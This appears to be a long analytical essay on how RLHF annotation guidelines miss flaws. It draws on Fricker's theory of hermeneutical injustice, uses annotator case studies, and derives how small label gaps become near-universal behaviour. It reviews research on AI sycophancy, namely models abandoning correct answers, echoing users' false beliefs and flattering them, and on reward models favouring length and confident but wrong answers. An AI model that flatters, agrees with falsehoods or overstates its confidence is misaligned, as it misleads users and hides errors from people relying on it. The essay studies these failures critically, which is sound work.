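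They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Ninety percent treated values as measurable, and 91 percent named no particular group whose values the model should follow. Only 3 percent gave what the researchers call a "thick" description, one that describes values in their social context.

These percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers agreed 75.1 percent of the time on whether a paper defines value, but kappa was only 0.221, because most answers were "no" and they would have agreed about 68 percent of the time by chance. They agreed 51 percent of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. They describe their overall agreement as around 85 percent, but their figures for individual questions average about 70 percent. The sample also leans towards preferences, since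 all four starting papers are about training on human feedback or closely related methods.

The finding that most of these papers don't define values probably still holds, and the omission isn't always a fault. Someone who invents a better way to fit a reward model to labels can leave it to others to define what the labels mean. But if researchers don't define it, whoever writes the guidelines has to, and if the guidelines are vague, annotators like Ruth have to decide.

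### How a new flaw gets into the guidelines

Smart and colleagues changed their guidelines partway through. They had assumed that papers on value alignment would discuss human values, so their first list of questions didn't ask whether a paper defined them. They added that question after seeing on a first reading how few did. They also added a question about whether researchers had consulted any people, after noticing how many papers used language models instead.

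OpenAI describes a similar process for the Model Spec. The public sends in confusing cases and complaints, and staff notice patterns during testing. Anyone at the company may propose a change, but people from several departments must approve it. The company thinks a good new rule should let one reader write a response that another can recognise as clearly acceptable or not. Authors add contrasting examples, and a set of tests checks whether models follow the rule.

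The 2025 Spec shows how fine the distinctions can become. In one example, a user believes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. OpenAI approves of a gentle response that calls this interesting and asks whether there were times it didn't happen. In the next example, the user says the experience is stressful, and OpenAI finds "minor issues" with the same kind of response because it ignores the signs of distress. The section appeared in a version published six months after GPT-4o had supported users' delusions, though that may not be the only reason for it.

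Naming a flaw in the guidelines doesn't guarantee that anyone will flag it. OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o but didn't flag sycophancy, even though the "sounding board" rule was already public. The Decoder had reported it before the release of GPT-4.5. A flaw like Ruth's has no rule or test yet. Before anyone can write one, someone has to collect the responses that bother annotators, compare them, and work out what they have in common.

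## When is a missing word an injustice?

The term "sexual harassment" came about when a group of women compared experiences that none of them had a name for. Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, tells the story of Carmita Wood, a Black single mother of two who took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. A promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a professor who kept touching her and made sexual gestures in front of her. The stress gave her chronic pain in one arm, and she quit in 1974 after failing to get a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left, and she could say only that her reasons were personal. New York's Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, whose women's group found that every member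 had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting and chose the term "sexual harassment" to advertise it.

An annotator who senses a flaw may also lack a word for it, either because the flaw is hard for anyone to describe or because the people who notice it have never had much say in which words everyone else learns. In the first case a company needs better descriptions, and in the second it may need to change who writes them.

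### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) distinguishes two ways of wronging people as knowers. The first, testimonial injustice, occurs when a hearer gives less credit to what a speaker says because of prejudice. The prejudice can be unconscious, and the speaker may be offering an opinion or a suggestion as well as a statement of fact. The hearer also loses, because she stays ignorant of something she could have learned.

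*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents had the words they needed to complain that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but officials didn't believe them and repeatedly dismissed them until academics found high levels of lead.

Hermeneutical injustice concerns interpretation, which is what "hermeneutical" refers to. The definition that Clanchy takes from Fricker's later work has three conditions:

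1. Someone has a social experience that it matters to her to have understood.
2. She tries to make sense of it, to herself or to others, and fails.
3. A significant cause of the failure is that a group she belongs to has had less than a fair share in shaping the concepts that everyone uses.

Wood's income depended on making the official understand her. She couldn't, and Fricker attributes the missing concept to women's exclusion from the institutions that decide what things mean. The third condition separates injustice from bad luck. Someone with a disease that no doctor has discovered can't explain her symptoms either, but she has suffered an injustice only if medicine neglected the disease because of who gets it. According to McGlynn's *Epistemic Injustice*, any injustice must be unfair and undeserved as well as harmful.

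The official who turned Wood down may have done nothing wrong as a listener. Fricker describes hermeneutical injustice as structural, with no individual perpetrator, though a listener who could have known better deserves some blame. Testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer. Over time, it can also cause hermeneutical injustice, because a group that others habitually disbelieve will struggle to get its concepts into general use.

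### Having the words and not being understood

Wood may have understood her experience better than the standard account suggests. Clanchy reports that several commentators doubt this account and ask why she would have taken her story to a feminist group if she had no idea what had happened to her. It is much less controversial that she couldn't make the official understand.

Fricker allows for this with a range of cases. At one end is Wood, who couldn't make sense of her own experience. At the other is Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* who is being stalked by a religious fanatic. Joe is educated, white and middle-class, and could explain his situation to almost anyone, but the police have no box for it on their form. In between are groups with a well-developed vocabulary that outsiders don't share. Fricker's example is the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war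 Britain. White Britons wondered whether to accept or reject the newcomers, but the children considered themselves British citizens already and didn't think their acceptance was Britain's decision to make.

*Hermeneutical Injustice* (Falbo, 2022) summarises two accounts of why marginalised groups' concepts fail to spread. Gaile Pohlhaus describes "willful hermeneutical ignorance", in which members of a dominant group could learn concepts that a marginalised group has already worked out but refuse to. Kristie Dotson calls the resulting wrong "contributory injustice", because the refusal stops people from contributing to the common stock of ideas.

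Falbo thinks that even these accounts focus too much on gaps. People can have a concept and still fail to apply it because they apply a more flattering or familiar one instead. Her example is Brock Turner, a Stanford swimmer who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman, Chanel Miller. People had understood the word "rapist" for decades, but they pictured a stranger or a monster, and Turner fitted their picture of a "golden boy". His father's letter to the judge praised his inner strength. The remedy would have been to weaken the influence of the "golden boy" image rather than to add a word.

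Annotation guidelines supply concepts such as "friendly", "empathetic" and "professional". An annotator may know exactly what is wrong with a response but find that the guidelines already describe the fault as a virtue.

### Four annotators

An annotator on her fortieth response of the day finds the writing stale. The sentences all have the same neat shape and she feels she has read the ending before, but she can't say what makes the writing stale, and the guidelines don't mention staleness. She meets the second condition at most. She lacks the vocabulary to describe the problem, but the prose isn't a social experience of hers that she needs others to understand, and nobody has shut people like her out of literary criticism. The label may still lose useful information, which a company has good commercial reasons to care about.

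Perhaps annotators as a class are excluded in the sense of the third condition, since they have little say in the guidelines, but the stale prose case still fails the first condition. That condition would be met if the annotators' own treatment were at stake, for instance if violent material distressed them and their employer's forms could record this only as slow work. Ruth's unease about the business plan also fails the first condition. The founder may lose money because Ruth can't explain her unease, but it concerns a piece of advice rather than her own treatment, and nothing suggests that anyone excluded her from the vocabulary she would need.

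A user mentions that she uses a wheelchair and asks how to prepare for a job interview. Response A says it is inspiring that she hasn't given up and then gives advice, while Response B only gives advice. The guidelines reward empathy, and most annotators choose A. A disabled annotator chooses B because A demeans the user by treating an ordinary job application as heroic.

This is the strongest of the four cases. How an assistant talks to disabled people matters to the annotator, and she has good reason to want its designers to understand her objection. If they read her label as a dislike of warmth, she has failed to make that objection understood. Whether the third condition holds depends on why they misread the label. Falbo cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that the disability rights movement had to create the idea of disability pride in opposition to a dominant association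 of disability with tragedy and shame. If the designers' idea of kindness comes from that association, and disabled people had little part in forming it, the annotator suffers a hermeneutical injustice. This injustice is closer to Falbo's type than to Wood's, because "demeaning" is an ordinary word and "inspiring" has displaced it.

The details of the case determine what kind of injustice it is, if any. If she explains and the designers won't make the effort to learn, Pohlhaus's and Dotson's accounts fit better. If they discount her objection because they think disabled people are touchy, the injustice is testimonial. And if they understand her perfectly but have evidence that most disabled users like response A, they simply disagree with her. Hermeneutical justice requires that others can understand her, but they may still decide against her.

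A company screens annotators against gold labels, which are answers the test's designers fixed in advance. The answer key marks one sentence as ungrammatical, though it is correct in the dialect one annotator grew up with. She marks it as grammatical and loses the point. She could easily explain why the sentence is correct, and linguists have terms for its grammar, so no concept is missing. If the designers trust their key over her because they look down on the dialect, this is testimonial injustice. If they have never come across the dialect, they have made an honest mistake, though it is still unfair to her if she loses the job because of it.

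An automatic check complicates this because it gives no credit to anyone who contradicts the key, whatever their background. The prejudice, if there is any, entered when someone wrote the key. On the earlier screening test, which required 15 matches out of 20, candidates who match each gold label 80 percent of the time have about an 80 percent chance of passing. Suppose three of the 20 labels wrongly treat the dialect as an error. A speaker who answers those three correctly by her dialect's grammar, and matches the other 17 at the same 80 percent rate, has only a 31 percent chance of passing. The company then has few annotators who speak the dialect and hardly anyone to point out that the key is wrong, so a testimonial wrong has led to the kind of exclusion that the third condition describes.

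Suppose five annotators compare two responses about a common painkiller. One of them, a nurse, sees that the more popular response gives a dangerous dose for someone with liver disease. The other four don't notice, and the company trains on the majority's choice. This is a bad way of combining evidence, but it isn't hermeneutical injustice, because the nurse has the words and knowledge to explain the danger, and her warning concerns a drug rather than her own social experience. If the rule counts every vote equally, it isn't testimonial injustice either, because nobody judged her less credible out of prejudice. It would become testimonial injustice if the company let experts overrule the majority but listened to doctors and ignored nurses out of prejudice.

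Her case resembles Joe's in that the screen has no box for what she wants to report. But Joe needed the police to understand something that was happening to him.

| Annotator | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the prose stale | Lack of vocabulary | The trouble concerns how the company treats her, and people like her had no say in the terms |
| Finds the sympathy demeaning | Probably hermeneutical injustice | The designers understand her and disagree |
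| Contradicts the key on her own dialect | Testimonial injustice, if prejudice lies behind the key | The designers made an honest mistake |
| Sees a dangerous dose and loses the vote | Poor use of evidence | The company discounts her because of who she is |

### Extending the theory to generative AI

Kay and colleagues extend Fricker's theory to systems that produce text and images, and describe four kinds of injustice. A model can repeat prejudiced claims from its training data, and people can use a model to fabricate such claims. A model that lacks the concepts to interpret a group's experiences can misrepresent that group. A model can also give some people worse information than others because of who they are or what language they speak.

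The examples come from early systems. In January 2023 the monitoring company NewsGuard gave ChatGPT 100 prompts based on known false stories, and it repeated the false story in 80 of its responses, including the claim that parents grieving after the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. Image prompts for selfies with people from the past produced Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors with the same broad American grin. In another study, GPT-3.5 gave lower average death tolls for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

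These faults fit Fricker's conditions to differing degrees. Kay and colleagues concede that the NewsGuard test simulated misinformation and didn't catch anyone using it. Giving different death tolls in different languages makes access to facts unequal, but it doesn't stop anyone from making an experience understood. The grins are the best candidate for a hermeneutical wrong. But Kay and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the limits of the models, whereas Fricker's third condition requires exclusion as a cause. A surplus of smiling American photographs in the training data could produce the same pictures, and we can't tell from the pictures alone whether that surplus counts as exclusion.

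The paper suggests that fine-tuning can leave such misunderstandings in place, because annotators who share a mistaken picture of some group won't mark down answers that repeat it. Kay and colleagues also argue that training on human feedback pushes a model towards a "neutral" voice that is really the dominant group's. Both claims are plausible, and the first follows almost directly from how reward models learn. But the paper's examples don't show how much of the problem comes from annotators and how much from the pretraining text.

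### Whose perspectives go into the labels?

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs*, argue for more pluralism in who gives feedback and who writes the guidelines. They draw on a tradition in the philosophy of science which holds that people in different social positions notice different things. For example, primatologists focused on males when explaining social hierarchy until more women entered the field and drew attention to what the females were doing.

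The paper applies this to the InstructGPT annotators. In OpenAI's voluntary survey of them, 89 percent of respondents had a university degree and none were 65 or older. The paper's text also describes the group as almost half American, but the survey table it reprints gives 17 percent. Even accurate figures would reveal little about who could spot a particular flaw. Ruth doubted the praise because she had read other business plans, and demographic surveys don't cover that kind of experience.

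The argument is stronger for guidelines. González Barman and colleagues argue that a uniform group of engineers can't include points of view it can't conceive of, however hard it tries to imagine them. They want a panel with varied backgrounds to write the guidelines and handle annotators who depart from them. When someone's labels look wrong, the panel would ask whether she has made a mistake or holds values that the guidelines left out. That question would have helped the disabled annotator and the dialect speaker by giving them a chance to explain before being removed.

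González Barman and colleagues also suggest that annotators shouldn't aim for balance. A company could instead ask some to judge as liberals and others as conservatives, then combine their labels to get balance. This would be more honest than asking everyone to feign neutrality. But in the combined labels, the majority can still outvote disabled annotators, as it outvoted those who sensed the flattery in the business plan example. If 15 percent of annotators are disabled and never choose the "inspiring" response, while the rest choose it 80 percent of the time, that response still gets 68 percent of the labels. Recruiting a representative group therefore changes little by itself. González Barman and colleagues seem aware of this, since they also propose keeping several reward models and slightly over-representing marginalised groups to see whether the model's behaviour changes, though they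 don't report trying this.

They also propose giving more weight to annotators with relevant expertise and a record of trustworthiness, perhaps through peer review or a reputation system. This could work against their other proposals. It would help the nurse but could harm the dialect speaker, whose reputation would depend on colleagues who think her grammar is wrong.

### Three student projects on ADHD

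Three June 2025 bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology apply hermeneutical injustice to human feedback, each using people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as its example. The studies are small, and none shows that changing the feedback process makes a model understand people with ADHD better.

In *Unheard and Misunderstood*, Mockaitytė (2025) reviewed published descriptions of RLHF, without participants, to find stages that might exclude or misrepresent adults with ADHD. One risk she identifies is that an annotator can't reject both responses when both misrepresent the annotator's experience. This is another case of a flaw that both responses share. The other risks, such as a reward model suppressing unusual ways of speaking, are conceptual.

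In the companion thesis *Unheard and Misunderstood*, Yotkov (2025) built an annotation screen for people with ADHD. It showed one question at a time, displayed a countdown, kept the guidelines within reach, and made users wait two seconds before confirming a label. Through personal contacts, Yotkov recruited seven people aged 18 to 25 who reported having ADHD. Each had five minutes to rate three answers to each of five everyday questions as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful. Six finished in time, and none was distracted for long.

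On average, 43 percent of the participants' labels differed from the answers Yotkov had fixed beforehand, compared with about 67 percent expected from random clicking. He treats these differences as mislabelling, though he acknowledges his own answers may have introduced bias. Three participants checked the guidelines because they weren't sure what they were judging, and one of them wanted to know whether an answer had to be correct or only sound helpful. So some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings of an unclear word. This is awkward for a study of hermeneutical injustice, because a researcher without ADHD judged the labels of people with ADHD against his own answers.

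The study also had no comparison group and didn't test the new screen against an ordinary one, so it can't show that the design helped. The questions weren't about ADHD either. The thesis is better evidence about whether people can comfortably do annotation work than about whether others understand them, though people who can't do the work can't influence the labels.

Turgut (2025), in *Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice*, tested a screen that guides users through giving feedback on how accurately a model describes their experience. Eight people with ADHD tried it, and Turgut reports that their feedback was more concrete and precise than feedback from existing methods. The thesis comes closest to the original problem because it starts from the premise that people who suffer hermeneutical injustice struggle to put their objections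 into words. The trial is encouraging, but with so few participants it provides only limited evidence.

### Is the concept stretched too far?

Sceptics might say that philosophers now find hermeneutical injustice everywhere. Clanchy lists writers who have applied it to survivors of the Armenian genocide, asexual people, asylum seekers, stand-up comedians, academic philosophers and animals, though he is sceptical about animals. Extending the term to annotators who dislike a chatbot's prose would make it nearly useless and could seem insulting to people like Wood.

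The conditions still seem to exclude some cases, since probably only one of the four qualifies as hermeneutical injustice. But they are looser than they first appear, because Fricker accepts cases that involve no oppression, such as teenagers in the early 1960s who couldn't get their parents to understand rock and roll. If that counts, calling something a hermeneutical injustice shows little about how serious it is. A company would still have to ask whom the misunderstanding harms, and how.

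Another objection is that annotators agree to a narrow task. A company pays them to apply its guidelines, and nobody promises to listen to their views on disability or prose. This is a good answer to the annotator who finds the prose stale. It works less well for the disabled annotator, because the demeaning reply will mainly reach users, who didn't sign her contract. Her agreement also has limits. Wood had accepted a job too, but she hadn't agreed that her objections to mistreatment should make no sense to anyone.

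The objection does identify a danger in the remedies, though. A company that wants to be fair might repeatedly press disabled annotators to explain what demeans them to people who could have learned it from a book. Clanchy argues that people sometimes benefit from not being understood, and criticises the literature for ignoring this. Fricker gives an example from the novelist Alice Walker, who grew up under segregation in the American South. Walker's parents taught their children to regard white people as stunted and to treat their conduct like the weather. The family understood racism clearly and had good reasons to keep that understanding among themselves.

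Clanchy also proposes removing the need to be understood. With a generous basic income, Wood wouldn't have had to explain anything to the Department of Labor. In annotation, the equivalent would be to stop tying pay to matching disputed gold labels. The dialect speaker's answer would still puzzle the designers, but she wouldn't lose her job over it.

Developers might reply, more fundamentally, that they have a right to set the standard for their own product. Coyne's account of annotators who extend the designers' judgement supports this, at least for matters such as tone. It would also be strange if every excluded group had to get its way. An annotator from a small religious community might find any friendly mention of gay parents demeaning, and might rightly say that the guideline writers have never understood her community. González Barman and colleagues would exclude racist and sexist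 values from the guidelines and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary, though they admit that its interpretation is controversial.

A developer's right to decide seems compatible with Fricker's theory, which concerns whether people can make themselves understood before anyone decides. If a developer can state the disabled annotator's objection in terms she accepts, and then overrules it, the decision may be poor, but the developer has understood her. If the developer instead records the objection as "dislikes warmth", they haven't considered it and can't claim to have exercised judgement about it.

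### How could anyone tell exclusion from difficulty?

Annotators' silence about a flaw looks the same whether its cause is exclusion or the difficulty of describing the flaw. Testing who understands a complaint could begin to separate the two. Disabled annotators could write a sentence about what is wrong with each response they object to. Other disabled people and the guideline writers would then read the sentence and pick which of two new responses has the same fault, with a 50 percent chance of guessing right. If neither group does better than guessing, the flaw is probably hard to describe. If both groups choose correctly 85 percent of the time, the guideline writers understand the objection, and any remaining dispute is about values or priorities. If disabled readers score 85 percent and the guideline writers 55, the explanation works for disabled readers but not for the guideline writers.

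That last result wouldn't prove an injustice. Wine tasters would probably produce the same result, since they understand one another's descriptions better than outsiders do, and nobody has wronged them. Showing that exclusion is the cause would take an experiment on who writes the guidelines. A company could give several panels the same troubling examples and the same amount of time, and randomly choose half of the panels to include disabled members with an equal say. If the panels with disabled members usually name the fault and write a rule that other annotators can apply, while the rest usually miss it, then excluding disabled people probably kept the fault unnamed. If the other panels also find it when given another week, the difficulty of naming it is the better explanation.

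Prejudice against speakers is easier to test. Researchers could show reviewers the same written objection to a gold label, each time with a randomly chosen author profile. If reviewers uphold it 60 percent of the time for one kind of author and 40 percent for another, the difference must come from the profile.

People who have the words may also stay silent because they expect nobody to listen. Kay and colleagues mention Dotson's term for this, "testimonial smothering". An anonymous feedback channel that can't affect anyone's pay would help detect it. If annotators who had never complained raised clear, specific objections there, their earlier silence wasn't due to a lack of words.

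Companies could start with records they may already have. A list of the gold labels each group of candidates failed, with any explanations the candidates gave, would show whether people had been pointing out the same fault for months before the company removed them for low accuracy.

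## What do assistants learn when a flaw goes unlabelled?

In the business plan example, 59 percent of the labels favoured the flattering response, mainly because most annotators missed the flattery. Reinforcement learning turns a small gap in scores into behaviour, so an assistant trained on those labels could end up flattering founders almost every time.

### From 59 percent to 97 percent

For a single request, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes response y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward model's score. Training looks for the p that maximises

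average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Both averages run over the trained assistant's own responses, and β is again the weight of the drift penalty. Now define a second set of probabilities:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes them add up to one. Solving this equation for r(y) and putting the result into the first expression gives

β log Z − β × average of log(p(y) / q(y))

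Training can't change Z, and the remaining average is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The best possible assistant therefore has exactly the probabilities q. Comparing two responses cancels Z and leaves the rule used earlier for a 60–40 split:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

The 59:41 split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering response by exp(3.64), or about 38.

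| β | Odds multiplied by | Flattering share, if it began at 50% | If it began at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 59% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 67% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 38 | 97% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 1,450 | 99.9% | 99% |

Even when faint unease changes some labels, its effect can disappear at this stage. In an earlier example, unease cut the flattering response's lead from 0.8 to 0.6. With β at 0.1, this lowers the multiplier from about 2,980 to about 400, but an assistant that began by flattering 50 percent of the time ends up flattering more than 99 percent of the time in both cases.

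The figure of 38 assumes that the reward model reproduces the 59:41 split exactly, that the assistant can assign any probabilities to its responses, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training only approximates these conditions. The calculation also gives every flattering response one score and every critical response another.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) drop that last simplification in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They prove that flattery becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's flattering responses than among its other responses. When the drift penalty is strong (large β), this amounts to comparing average scores. When it is weak, a few very high scores can determine the result. Suppose every critical response scores 0.3, while 90 percent of flattering ones score 0 and 10 percent score 1. The critical responses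 have the higher average, and with β at 1 flattery becomes rarer. With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery grow about 110-fold, because the assistant learns to write the few flattering responses that score 1.

Picking the highest-scoring of several responses amplifies flattery too, and in this case the size of the score gap doesn't matter. If 5 percent of an assistant's responses flatter and those always score slightly higher than the rest, the top-scoring response out of 16 will flatter 56 percent of the time.

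### Three ways to end up with the same label

An annotator who chooses a flawed response may like the flawed feature, fail to notice the flaw, or, like Ruth, sense a problem but have no way to record it. Training amplifies the resulting gap the same way in all three cases.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by how annotators behave. Annotators who like a feature should keep choosing it after someone points out its drawbacks. Those who missed a flaw should choose differently with more time or better tools. Those who sensed a problem should reveal it outside the label, perhaps in a comment or a low confidence rating. Most studies of what assistants learn from preference labels collected only the labels.

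### Longer answers

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. Reward models learn this pattern. All ten that the researchers tested scored detailed versions of GPT-4's answers above the originals, and the originals above concise versions. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the lengths of 4,000 responses and their scores from a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data.

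Some of the preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer often contains more of what the user needs. But reward models seem to rely on length more than the labels justify. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each pair during training. The model was close to undecided on most pairs. Where it was confident, it mostly followed length, including on pairs it ranked the wrong way round. Length bias also persisted after attempts to balance the data. Length is easy for a model to learn, unlike hollow praise, so a reward model can turn annotators' mild preference for detail into a firm rule that none of them held.

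*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously take length as a sign of quality. If so, they are failing to notice padding, but the datasets are equally consistent with a real preference for detail. Not everyone shares that preference, since Zhang and colleagues found that length was a likely source of disagreement in about four in ten diverging pairs. None of this evidence shows whether annotators thought a long response was padded and chose it anyway. Formatting raises the same difficulty, because bullet points can make an answer easier to use or merely make it look organised.

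Corrections have also worked best on length bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* reduced it by changing how the reward model learns. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that assistants trained with its corrected reward model won more comparisons after adjusting for length. Both methods depend on a computer's ability to count words, and engineers have no similar measure for praise that would suit any plan.

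### Agreeing with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. The assistants also praised arguments and poems more when users said they liked them.

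To see whether preference labels encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model then predicted the annotators' choices from those features. It was right on 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of annotators choosing it, though not always the best. Annotators were also more likely to choose the more truthful response.

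No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but even a 56:44 preference multiplies the odds of the preferred response about 11-fold when β is 0.1.

The analysis held truthfulness constant, so it suggests that annotators liked agreement itself. A second experiment gives more support to the idea that they missed errors. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and paired a persuasive response endorsing each one with a response that corrected it and explained why. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the false response higher for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the false response higher for 95 percent of all the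 misconceptions.

Using that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, assistants repeated users' mistakes less often and were less swayed by suggested answers.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They took many questions in which the user was mistaken, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from larger and larger sets made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. An average over all questions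 can therefore hide a large increase in agreement on some of them.

Obvious flaws are less of a worry than faint ones. Whether agreement scores higher on average depends on the average log-odds across pairs, not on how many pairs it wins. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is outrageous. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so a strong drift penalty would make agreement rarer. A flaw that nobody can quite name provokes no such strong rejection to offset its many small wins.

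Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might reward agreement because it feels supportive, even to someone who doesn't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that if shared mistaken beliefs matter, labels should be more biased when the person who wrote the request also judges the responses. Neither reason covers an annotator who senses that the agreement is hollow but can't record it. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off are the closest known case, but they weren't labelling pairs of responses.

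They also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. For the 59:41 split, this penalty equals the score gap of 0.36. Applying it requires a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief, so the penalty can't help with a flaw that nobody has described.

### Was the assistant like this already?

Preference labels may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These models first learn to continue text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learn from preferences. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finish with reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent.

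| Test | Model | Text only | After examples | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when the user objects | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
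| Validates the user or avoids plain advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Learning from preferences raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. The example answers mattered more on the last two tests. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. In each model, the four datasets that triggered it most all consisted of example answers. Many high-scoring texts included named characters and cheerful words such as "glad".

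The results are less favourable to preference data than the title suggests. SmolLM3 already shared the user's opinion 92 percent of the time before it saw any preferences, which left little room for an increase. OLMo 3 was the only model whose preference data triggered the internal pattern more strongly than its examples did, and its score rose on all three tests. In all three models, the preferred responses triggered the pattern more than the rejected ones. Larger commercial models that had themselves learned from preferences wrote many of the example answers, so some of the flattery in the examples may have come from earlier annotators. As a first check on human choices, the researchers scored a separate collection, Stanford Human Preferences, which triggered the pattern less than either kind of training data.

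In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the conflict between studies by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Models trained only to continue text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and generally further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every version with later training gave way more often. The released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least certain.

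Preference labels didn't always cause this either. Tülu 3 gave way most after training on examples, and preference training then reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at each stage of training.

Yao and colleagues also explain why a model can look less sycophantic without being so. Suppose a model favours its own answer by 1 point on a log-odds scale, and a user's suggestion shifts it 2 points towards a different answer, so it switches. If training raises the initial lead to 3, the same suggestion no longer changes the answer, though it still shifts the model by 2 points. Later training did increase the models' typical lead, by a factor of between two and twenty.

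Labels can still contribute to a flaw by failing to penalise it. If annotators are indifferent to the flaw, the score gap is zero, training multiplies the odds by exp(0) = 1, and the flaw stays as common as it was. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about Claude 2, which was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. A reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it. An unlabelled flaw can therefore survive from the original text or the example answers even if no annotator ever favoured it.

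Some newer models do better. The final SmolLM3 dropped fewer right answers under pressure than any of its earlier versions in the table. In the study by Yao and colleagues, the released Qwen2.5 kept about three quarters of its most firmly held answers when a user proposed an alternative, while several other models gave up nearly all of theirs. But these are small open models. Companies don't publish intermediate versions of their commercial assistants, so outsiders can't trace the same changes in them.

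### Confidence over honest doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 exam questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023. Without special instructions, the models expressed confidence or doubt in only about 5 percent of answers. When the researchers asked them to do so, they expressed confidence in 20 percent of responses and doubt in 14 percent. Of the confident answers, 47 percent were wrong.

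The researchers traced this overconfidence largely to training on human feedback, and found that annotators were biased against responses that expressed uncertainty. Annotators might simply find hedging tiresome, or they might be sensibly treating confidence as a sign of accuracy. In this study, 53 percent of confident answers were right, compared with 32 percent of doubtful ones, so an annotator who can't check an answer does better by choosing the confident one. Training then makes confidence a less reliable sign, because an assistant can learn to sound sure more easily than it can learn to be right. Under the second explanation, annotators favour overconfident answers because they don't notice the errors, but Zhou and colleagues' results don't rule out either explanation.

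The habit harms users. In one experiment, 25 people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer to questions about obscure capital cities, seeing only how the answer began. They relied on it nearly 90 percent of the time if it began confidently or as a plain statement with no sign of confidence, and looked the answer up about 90 percent of the time if it began with doubt. In a longer game of 50 questions, just five overconfident errors among the first 20 lowered people's scores, and the effect lasted into later rounds in which the AI's wording was accurate again.

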